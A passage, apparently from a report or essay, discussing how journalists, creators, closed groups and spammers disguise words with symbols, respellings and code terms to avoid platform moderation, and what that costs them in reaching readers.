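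Journalists who have to reach a general audience take this drawback seriously. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle also disguises words, because platforms flag some of its videos about drug policy and extremism. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Marzano, a member of its team, explains that they use symbols, numbers and asterisks but avoid substitute words, which may be specific to one language, culture or group. The creators whom Klug and colleagues interviewed similarly said that disguising words helped them avoid penalties but often made it harder to produce good content.

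*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) notes that other users disguise words so that only certain people will understand them. On Instagram, extreme respellings of tags earned more likes but no more comments, which suggests that members who already knew the tags had no trouble reading them.

How much the adversary loses therefore depends mainly on whether they are writing to strangers. A closed group can explain its code in private, and if all its members understand it, the code words in the table reach 80% of them. A spammer has had no earlier contact with most recipients, so can't teach them a code first. "C@sh" needs no explanation, so spammers have good reason to keep using such spellings in sentences where people would expect "cash".
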